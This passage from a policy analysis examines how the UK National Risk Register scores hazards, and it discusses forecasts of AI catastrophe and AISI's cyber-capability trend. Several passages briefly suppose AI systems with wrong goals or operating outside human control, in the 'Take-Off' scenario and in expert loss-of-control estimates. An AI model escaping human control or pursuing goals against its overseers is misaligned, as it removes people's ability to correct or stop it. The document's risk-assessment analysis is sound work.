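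The entry was more than symbolic, because it led to plans and to an exercise that found real weaknesses, but it didn't make ministers fix those weaknesses.

The choice of scenario also caused problems. In the 2017 register, officials assumed that an emerging infectious disease, a category that included new coronaviruses, might cause up to 100 deaths. A peer who opened a debate on the committee's report in January 2023 put the actual toll of Covid-19 at about 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). A badly chosen AI scenario could mislead planners in the same way. If they prepared only for a day-long chatbot outage, they might feel ready for AI emergencies in general.

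The argument about budgets is weaker than the one about planning. The government has already found money for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents with AI agents, without an AI entry in the public register. An entry doesn't guarantee money either. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Lords committee that the 2020 register was not much of a guide to prioritising resources. The current register lists more than twice as many risks.

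Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told the same committee that officials used the assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but less consistently to prevent them. An AI entry could likewise help hospitals and councils cope when a model they rely on fails, but it would probably do much less to stop a company from building a dangerous one. Campaigners who care most about prevention are probably right to ask for laws first.

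## Can the scoring method handle a new and fast-changing risk?

If the UK government added an AI entry to the National Risk Register (NRR), officials would have to score it with a method they designed for floods, accidents and attacks. The method could probably score a limited AI failure, as long as officials updated the entry often and accepted a lot of uncertainty. It works much less well for the most extreme AI risks, or for any estimate five years ahead.

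Most of these weaknesses affect other risks too, and reviewers had found them by 2024. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the first external review of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The reviewers consulted more than 130 stakeholders and made 13 recommendations, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) identified five major flaws in how officials had assessed the risk of a pandemic. Boyd and Wilson's *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023) criticised several countries' national risk assessments for omitting almost all of the largest risks and for not justifying their basic assumptions.

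### How much can change within the horizon?

An AI accident would be assessed over a five-year horizon, like other non-malicious risks, although AI is probably changing faster than most of the threats assessed over a two-year horizon.

Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Length is the time a human expert would need, and "reliably" means the model succeeds 80% of the time. At that rate, the tasks would become about 12 times as long in the 18 months between the 2025 and 2026 registers, about 28 times as long in two years and about 4,000 times as long in five.

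The minister's figure comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute gives 4.7 months as its February 2026 estimate, down from eight months in November 2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used a similar method and got 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Small differences in the rate matter a lot over five years:

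| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 5-fold | 8-fold | 180-fold |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 9-fold | 19-fold | 1,500-fold |
| 5 months (Narayan) | 12-fold | 28-fold | 4,000-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 14-fold | 34-fold | 7,000-fold |

When AISI revised its estimate, the implied growth over two years roughly quadrupled, but the implied growth over five years rose almost 40-fold. An official who used the earlier estimate to assess the risk of an AI accident over five years would have had a badly outdated figure within three months.

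AI has already improved this fast in a related field, software. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites figures from METR, a research non-profit, on the length of tasks that models complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

A single likelihood also does not show when the danger is greatest. Suppose the chance of an AI accident is 0.1% this year and triples every year, reaching 8.1% in the fifth. The chance of an accident over the five years is about 12%, which scores 4. A steady risk of 2.5% a year gets the same score, although it makes an accident in the first year 25 times more likely. If the assessment covered only two years, the growing risk would score 2.

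Defenders of the method can argue that the horizon only determines how far ahead a score looks, and that officials can change the score whenever they get new evidence. That is a good answer for the classified assessment, but users of the public register wait much longer to see those changes. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the 2023 edition relied on an assessment officials completed in 2022.

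### Why longer tasks don't mean proportionally more risk

AISI warns that its trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The institute had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Progress could slow if developers ran short of data or computing power. It could also outpace the trend, as it did in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, so its figures understate what they can do. The past trend is fairly solid, however, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

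Even with a perfect forecast of task length, officials wouldn't know how likely a disaster is. A risk with a 1% likelihood can't become 4,000 times more likely. AISI simulates attacks on small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered, whereas a real attacker has to get in and avoid detection.

Risk could also rise very unevenly as AI models become able to complete longer tasks. If an attack on a water company takes an expert 40 hours, a model that improves from one-minute tasks to ten-hour tasks may still be unable to carry it out alone, but a further fivefold improvement could make the attack possible. Task length is therefore more useful as a warning that officials should reassess a risk than as a multiplier for its score.

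### Worst cases that leave out the extremes

Excluding highly unlikely extremes keeps plans proportionate, but it can remove most of the expected harm. The NSRA's earlier entry limit was a 1 in 100,000 chance a year. A risk at that limit that would kill all 67 million people in the UK has an expected toll of 670 deaths a year, compared with 10 for a disaster that has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people.

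Boyd and Wilson argue in a summary of their paper that this is a practical problem even for people who care little about future generations. They estimate that several existential risks have a higher expected toll than all the risks governments usually include, even when counting only people alive today and only the next year. They found few if any existential risks in five national assessments, and Kevin Kohler found the same in nine. Norwegian officials, for example, noted that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees but did not consider the global consequences.

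The practice has continued. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticised a draft New Zealand government briefing for focusing on familiar local hazards and leaving out nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the UK's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that it wasn't reasonable to anticipate and plan for everything. That is convincing for a local council, which could do almost nothing about a permanent loss of control over AI, but less so for ministers, who can influence whether companies build dangerous systems. The worst AI scenarios would easily meet the European Commission's recommended test for including very rare risks, which according to Kohler's review is a likely impact above 0.6% of gross national income.

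### A top impact score with no ceiling

Each UK impact band for deaths has an upper limit five times that of the band below, except the top band, which has no upper limit. The pandemic scenario, with 840,000 deaths, therefore scores 5, as would the death of everyone in the UK or everyone on Earth. If officials continued the scale in the same way, the three would score 9, 11 and 14.

Other countries have the same problem. Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched COVID-19, and even those couldn't distinguish it from a worse pandemic. Boyd and Wilson also tested a matrix with six made-up risks. Three appeared close together in the highest-priority area, even though one had 20 times the expected deaths of another. Boyd and Wilson want governments to replace the matrix with a list ranked by expected harm.

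A ceiling on the scoring scale may not matter much to emergency responders. Every catastrophic risk already gets a central plan, and the written scenario usually includes a specific number of deaths. Beyond a certain scale, the government would be using everything it had anyway. But a minister dividing a prevention budget needs to know whether a risk could kill 2,000 people or 2 million. Adding more bands would fix this quite easily for pandemics, but for AI, officials would first need a credible estimate of the harm.

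### Likelihood without a history

Before COVID-19, a health department official put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the 20th century. Three events are a small sample, but they give some basis for an estimate. If the yearly chance of an AI disaster were constant, three years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record is even less informative than this suggests because the AI systems of three years ago were much weaker.

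Estimates for natural hazards can be uncertain too. Boyd and Wilson note that Swiss officials put the annual chance of a particular solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The officials kept the storm in their assessment both times, so an uncertain estimate isn't enough reason to exclude a risk.

The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that officials set priorities mainly by impact and by how prepared the country is, rather than by likelihood. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed. But officials can't ignore likelihood altogether, because there are far more conceivable disasters than they could prepare for. The Academy thought likelihood was still useful for frequent events, and for emergencies whose response capabilities take a long time to build.

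### One scenario for very different disasters

COVID-19 fell between the only two worst-case scenarios that UK officials had for infectious diseases in people. The 2019 assessment assumed 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and 200 from any other emerging disease. The Inquiry called the lack of a pandemic-scale scenario for a disease other than influenza a "fundamental error".

The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about the response. Officials assumed that no countermeasures would slow the influenza, but that basic contact tracing would control the other disease. The scores partly reflected these assumptions.

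Assumptions about the response would matter for AI too. The damage from a faulty model might be limited if the company withdrew it within an hour, but could be catastrophic if copies kept running in thousands of organisations for a month, so one score couldn't represent both cases.

When officials commissioned the 2021 review, they asked whether a risk should have several scenarios and what alternatives there were to a single worst case, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review*. The Academy recommended a range of scenarios for every risk.

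Hammond told the Inquiry that the secretariat didn't have the capacity to prepare multiple pandemic scenarios. The workload is a real constraint, since three scenarios for each of the 87 standalone risks in the 2026 register would mean writing and scoring 261. But officials could reserve the extra scenarios for risks where the response would differ greatly from one scenario to another, which probably includes AI.

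### Risks scored one at a time

The 95 entries in the register can form 4,465 pairs and 138,415 groups of three, so officials can't score every combination and still need to find the ones that matter. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned Hammond that the method didn't adequately capture how one risk could amplify another. She agreed that this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began before that happened.

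The response to an emergency can itself be a risk. In April 2022 a government board noted that lockdown had partly caused a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the pandemic assessments did not fully cover such measures. Similarly, an order to switch off a dangerous AI model could stop services in hospitals and banks that depend on it. Officials would need an estimate of that harm before the emergency, because they might have only hours to decide.

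Methods for tracing consequences from one system to another are still immature. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (2026) lists improving them as a research priority.

### Secrecy and outside challenge

Governments have good reason to keep parts of a risk assessment secret, since a list of weak points would help attackers. But the Royal Academy of Engineering found that secrecy can limit who takes part in the review and separate the analysts from the responders. It recommended that officials reconsider the classification of the NSRA and its parts to bring in more outside experts.

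Outsiders need to see the assumptions as well as the scores. Boyd and Wilson ranked their six hypothetical risks repeatedly, changing the scenario, the time horizon, the weight given to future harm and the rule for setting priorities. The order changed in seven of eight analyses. A reader who sees only the final ranking can't tell how much of it comes from these assumptions.

Outside review matters more for AI because many of the people who understand the newest models work outside government. The UK's loss-of-control scenarios are in an unpublished register, so those experts can't point out a missing step or an unrealistic assumption. Officials could probably publish an outline of each scenario without revealing which organisations are most vulnerable.

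### What the UK has changed

The Academy's review influenced the 2023 register, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023). The Academy recommended that the NSRA concentrate on acute risks and that a "separate but linked process" cover chronic ones. Officials adopted this split, which helps explain AI's current position.

After the Covid-19 Inquiry's report, the UK government made or began several more changes, which it described in July 2025:

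- It set up five groups of outside experts to challenge assessments, with three more due by early 2026. The subjects it named include human welfare, security and economics, but not AI.
- It was testing a digital version of the NSRA that lets officials analyse connections between risks.
- It planned the current review of how the NSRA handles multiple scenarios.
- It began work with the Academy on a pilot that would compare a risk's impact with the country's ability to respond.

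The Inquiry wanted a new approach that moved away from relying on single worst cases. The government has only partly made that change. In 2026 it still plotted reasonable worst-case scenarios on a matrix of likelihood and impact, and it doesn't appear to have published results from the pilot.

### Which remedies would help with AI?

**More frequent updates** are the simplest improvement. If the tasks AI can complete double in length every five months, they become about 12 times longer in 18 months but only about 50% longer in three months. The Academy suggested basing the timetable on how quickly each risk changes, so officials could review AI-sensitive entries every few months and flooding less often. Frequent updates help less with preparations that take years, such as training specialists.

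**Capability triggers** are test results that would show officials when an update is urgent. For example, officials could review the infrastructure entries when a model first completes both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A version of Mythos Preview did this in spring 2026, succeeding at the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts. But a trigger only works if the tests are hard enough to measure the capability it is set at. The longest task in AISI's main set takes an expert 12 hours, so a trigger set at 24 hours could not go off until AISI added longer tasks. The Academy also recommends reviewing an assessment after a near miss, which would reveal some problems that tests don't.

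Ranges would reflect the uncertainty better than single numbers. *Out of sight but still in mind*, a paper on risk assessment, argues that a probability can mislead unless assessors also judge how much knowledge supports it, so officials shouldn't dismiss a severe event as improbable when they know very little about it. The UK already publishes uncertainty ranges for its scores. A range for AI might run from 0.1% to 9%, which spans four of the five likelihood scores. That is too wide to rank AI against a flood, but it would show ministers that better evidence could change their priorities.

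Structured expert judgement is a more careful way to get those ranges. Researchers can test experts on questions whose answers the researchers already know, then give more weight to the experts who do well. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on ice sheets and sea-level rise, argues that missing data and untested models are normal in risk analysis. It calls "deep uncertainty" a "fig leaf" for returning to informal guesswork. This is a serious objection to RAND's decision not to estimate the risk from AI. But an expert who accurately predicts next year's test results may not be good at predicting an unprecedented disaster.

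The Academy's most radical proposal is to replace likelihood with preparedness on the matrix. Officials would write several scenarios for a risk, estimate their impacts and check whether the country could prevent, withstand and recover from them. High-impact risks with poor preparation would get attention first, and a risk would move across the matrix as plans improved. For AI, officials would ask practical questions, such as whether hospitals can work without a particular model, instead of arguing about probabilities. The Academy tested the idea on flooding, but people know much more about how to prepare for floods than for AI.

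### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not use scoring in its five AI scenarios for 2030. For the original 2023 set, it chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. Researchers removed those that didn't make sense, and experts voted on the remaining 13. In the 2026 update, the office added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the evidence.

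| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | the same | security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | systems are mostly secure and jobs adapt |
| Transformation Economy | the same | many people lose their jobs |
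| Take-Off | beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks |

The office argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, and it doesn't assess how likely each scenario is. Departments can test whether a policy would work in all five. The set includes an extreme case that the register's method would probably exclude, and the office warns that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments don't intervene. But the scenarios describe whole futures, not particular emergencies, so a hospital can't use them to work out how long it might have to operate without AI. They can also become outdated quickly, and the government didn't publish the 2023 set until April 2025.

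Officials could apply the ordinary scoring method to each of these scenarios. For an AI failure that disables several hospitals, a risk owner might estimate a 3% chance over five years if AI progress slows, 8% if it continues and 30% if it takes off. These made-up figures would score 3, 4 and 5. The owner wouldn't have to decide which scenario was most likely, and could update the entry as evidence came to favour one of them. Ministers would still have to choose which score to base their preparations on.

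## How far do official rankings differ from forecasters' estimates?

On the UK's scale, most forecasts of a global AI catastrophe would score 1 or 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Those scores would place it well below a pandemic, which scores 4 for likelihood, and possibly close to a national power outage. But if most of the danger comes in the next ten years, AI could get the same scores as a pandemic. There is no official score for AI to compare with these estimates.

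### Forecasts of the same catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Participants argued in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median AI expert estimated a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 2.13%.

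Months of discussion barely narrowed this gap, and neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

The institute has used the same 10% threshold in two newer projects. In May and June 2026 it surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the second project, a dashboard launched in September and based on the median forecast of four leading AI models.

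| Forecasters | Date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts gave lower long-run estimates than the tournament's experts, but they are a different group, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The LEAP experts also answered before the incidents with AI agents in July. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

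The LEAP experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if AI is only a capable assistant by then, and 1% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 23%, although the institute later corrected how it had reported those answers. If 23% is roughly right, the rapid scenario accounts for about 0.23 of the 0.3 percentage points of risk by 2030. Medians from different surveys don't combine exactly, but most of the near-term risk seems to come from a scenario the experts thought unlikely.

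### What AI researchers say when asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 participants. In one version of the extinction question, 1,321 of them were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

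That version of the question had no deadline, so nobody can convert the 5% into a likelihood over five years. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone.

Critics have also objected to the framing, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked an open question about what worried them most about AI. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, most didn't name an existential threat. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

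Who is asked matters at least as much. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. Expertise in building AI also isn't quite the same as expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

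AI models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the 2023 question from 241 models built by 33 developers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be.

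### Putting the forecasts on the UK matrix

The tournament's 12% covers about 78 years, while the UK register looks five years ahead for accidents. If the yearly chance stays constant, the conversion is simple:

- AI experts: 1 − 0.88^(5/78) ≈ 0.8%, which scores 2
- superforecasters: 1 − 0.9787^(5/78) ≈ 0.14%, which scores 1

The impact score would be 5 in both cases. If the UK lost a tenth of its population, about 6.7 million people would die, eight times as many as in the register's pandemic scenario. Even if the UK avoided 99.9% of those deaths, the remaining 6,700 would be well above the catastrophic threshold.

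Using the experts' figure, AI would be two boxes below the pandemic in the same column of the matrix. It would be in or near the same box as the national power outage, because the UK government puts the chance of an outage under 5%.

AI and the pandemic scenario are much closer in expected deaths than their boxes suggest. The experts' figure implies about 55,000 expected UK deaths from AI over five years, and the superforecasters' figure implies about 9,000, compared with 42,000 to 210,000 for the pandemic scenario.

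The assumption of a constant yearly risk doesn't match the forecasts, which place more of the risk after 2030. The tournament's experts gave only a 0.35% chance for the eight years to 2030, or about 0.2% over five years, which is on the border between scores of 1 and 2. Their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply an average of about 1.2% for each five-year period in between, a score of 3. Officials who accepted these forecasts would therefore have given AI a low score in 2022 and expected to raise it in the 2030s.

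The LEAP forecasts are easier to use because 2030 is only about four and a half years after the survey. The experts' 0.3% forecast would score 2. Under slow progress the score would be 1, and under rapid progress it would just reach 3.

### If the danger comes within ten years

Some researchers at AI companies think the risk is larger and much closer. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic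 and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years is equivalent to just over 5% over five years, which would put human extinction in the same box as a pandemic. Changing only the timing can have nearly as large an effect. The table below keeps the tournament's totals but changes when the danger falls.

| Total risk | Period | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
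|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13% | to 2100 | 0.14% | 1 |
| 2.13% | next ten years | 1.1% | 3 |
| 12% | to 2100 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 12% | next ten years | 6% | 4 |

Two people who agree on the total risk this century can still differ by two points on the register's scale if they disagree about how the risk is distributed over time. If the superforecasters' total is concentrated in a shorter period, it scores higher than the experts' total spread out to 2100.

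The near-term estimates come from a few people who chose to speak publicly, so they aren't a representative sample of AI researchers. The US survey of current and former officials about losing control of AI is also partly unrepresentative, because 93% of its 111 respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

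### Why the two kinds of number don't match

Pandemics show that a direct comparison can be misleading. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a disease killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at about 1.8%, which is 0.12% over five years at a constant rate. British officials put the chance of their pandemic scenario at 5–25%, at least 40 times as high. Both estimates could be right, because the British scenario is much less deadly, killing about one person in 80. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the tournament's threshold.

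When the same people used the same threshold for every risk, AI ranked higher. The superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for disease. By 2030, they put it at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI. A government could therefore reasonably rank AI far below nuclear war when looking five years ahead, but would put them close together when planning for the whole century.

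The forecasts also cover the whole world rather than one country. An AI failure that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the register's top impact score but wouldn't count towards any of the catastrophe forecasts. The purposes differ too, since the tournament's forecasters estimated the risk of extremes that the register's worst cases leave out.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are more relevant to the register. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 16% and 18%, respectively, within about five years. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyber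 attack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

On the UK's scale, fifty deaths is a "moderate" impact. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one in ten such events killed that many people in Britain, the likelihood would be about 1.6%, which scores 3.

*Prioritizing risks from AI* gives much higher estimates. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85%. That is hard to reconcile with LEAP's 16% for an event that could involve only 50 deaths. The vague category of intangible harm may explain some of the difference, but a risk owner's score could still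 vary greatly depending on which study they used.

### How accurate have the forecasters been?

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had done so by more:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
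| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is a good reason to be cautious about the superforecasters' very low estimates for 2030. But across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

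Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Newer forecasts of AI progress have had a similar problem. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the length of software tasks that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Over the previous nine months, the panel had also raised its expectations of AI's impact on society, with superforecasters raising theirs more than experts.

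This evidence doesn't establish who is right about catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. No scored question has tested anyone's judgement of whether a more capable AI system would cause mass deaths.

For dates after 2030, the tournament also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of the AI experts gave 3% by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. This is weak evidence for the lower number, since this group was only five people and predicting other participants' opinions is a different skill from predicting disasters.

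### Do registers understate AI, or are the forecasts too weak?

Even some low estimates support the case that registers understate AI risk. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.01% by 2030, or about 1 in 80,000 a year, which is just above the UK's earlier threshold for inclusion of 1 in 100,000. The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave 0.001%, which is below the threshold, but every expert median for 2030 is well above it.

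When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different catastrophic risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one by 2100. They may have thought AI safety was underfunded. If so, a low likelihood score isn't a good reason to leave AI without a plan.

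Sceptics reply that very little evidence supports the numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people who give a probability of "doom" mean different things by it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that data don't support. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong.

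The sceptics make a good case against giving AI a precise rank. The tournament's two groups differed 35-fold in their estimates for 2030, while a step on the register's likelihood scale is only about fivefold. But their argument doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible, because the same lack of evidence makes very low estimates unreliable too, including RAND's reassuring 30-year judgement and the superforecasters' numbers.

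Officials could use the forecasts to decide whether to write a scenario, since that decision requires much less precision than placing the scenario on the matrix. The forecasts of smaller disasters are probably the best place to start, because hospitals and councils could prepare for the events they describe. If the forecasters are roughly right about the timing, officials will also have some evidence of the forecasts' accuracy by the early 2030s.
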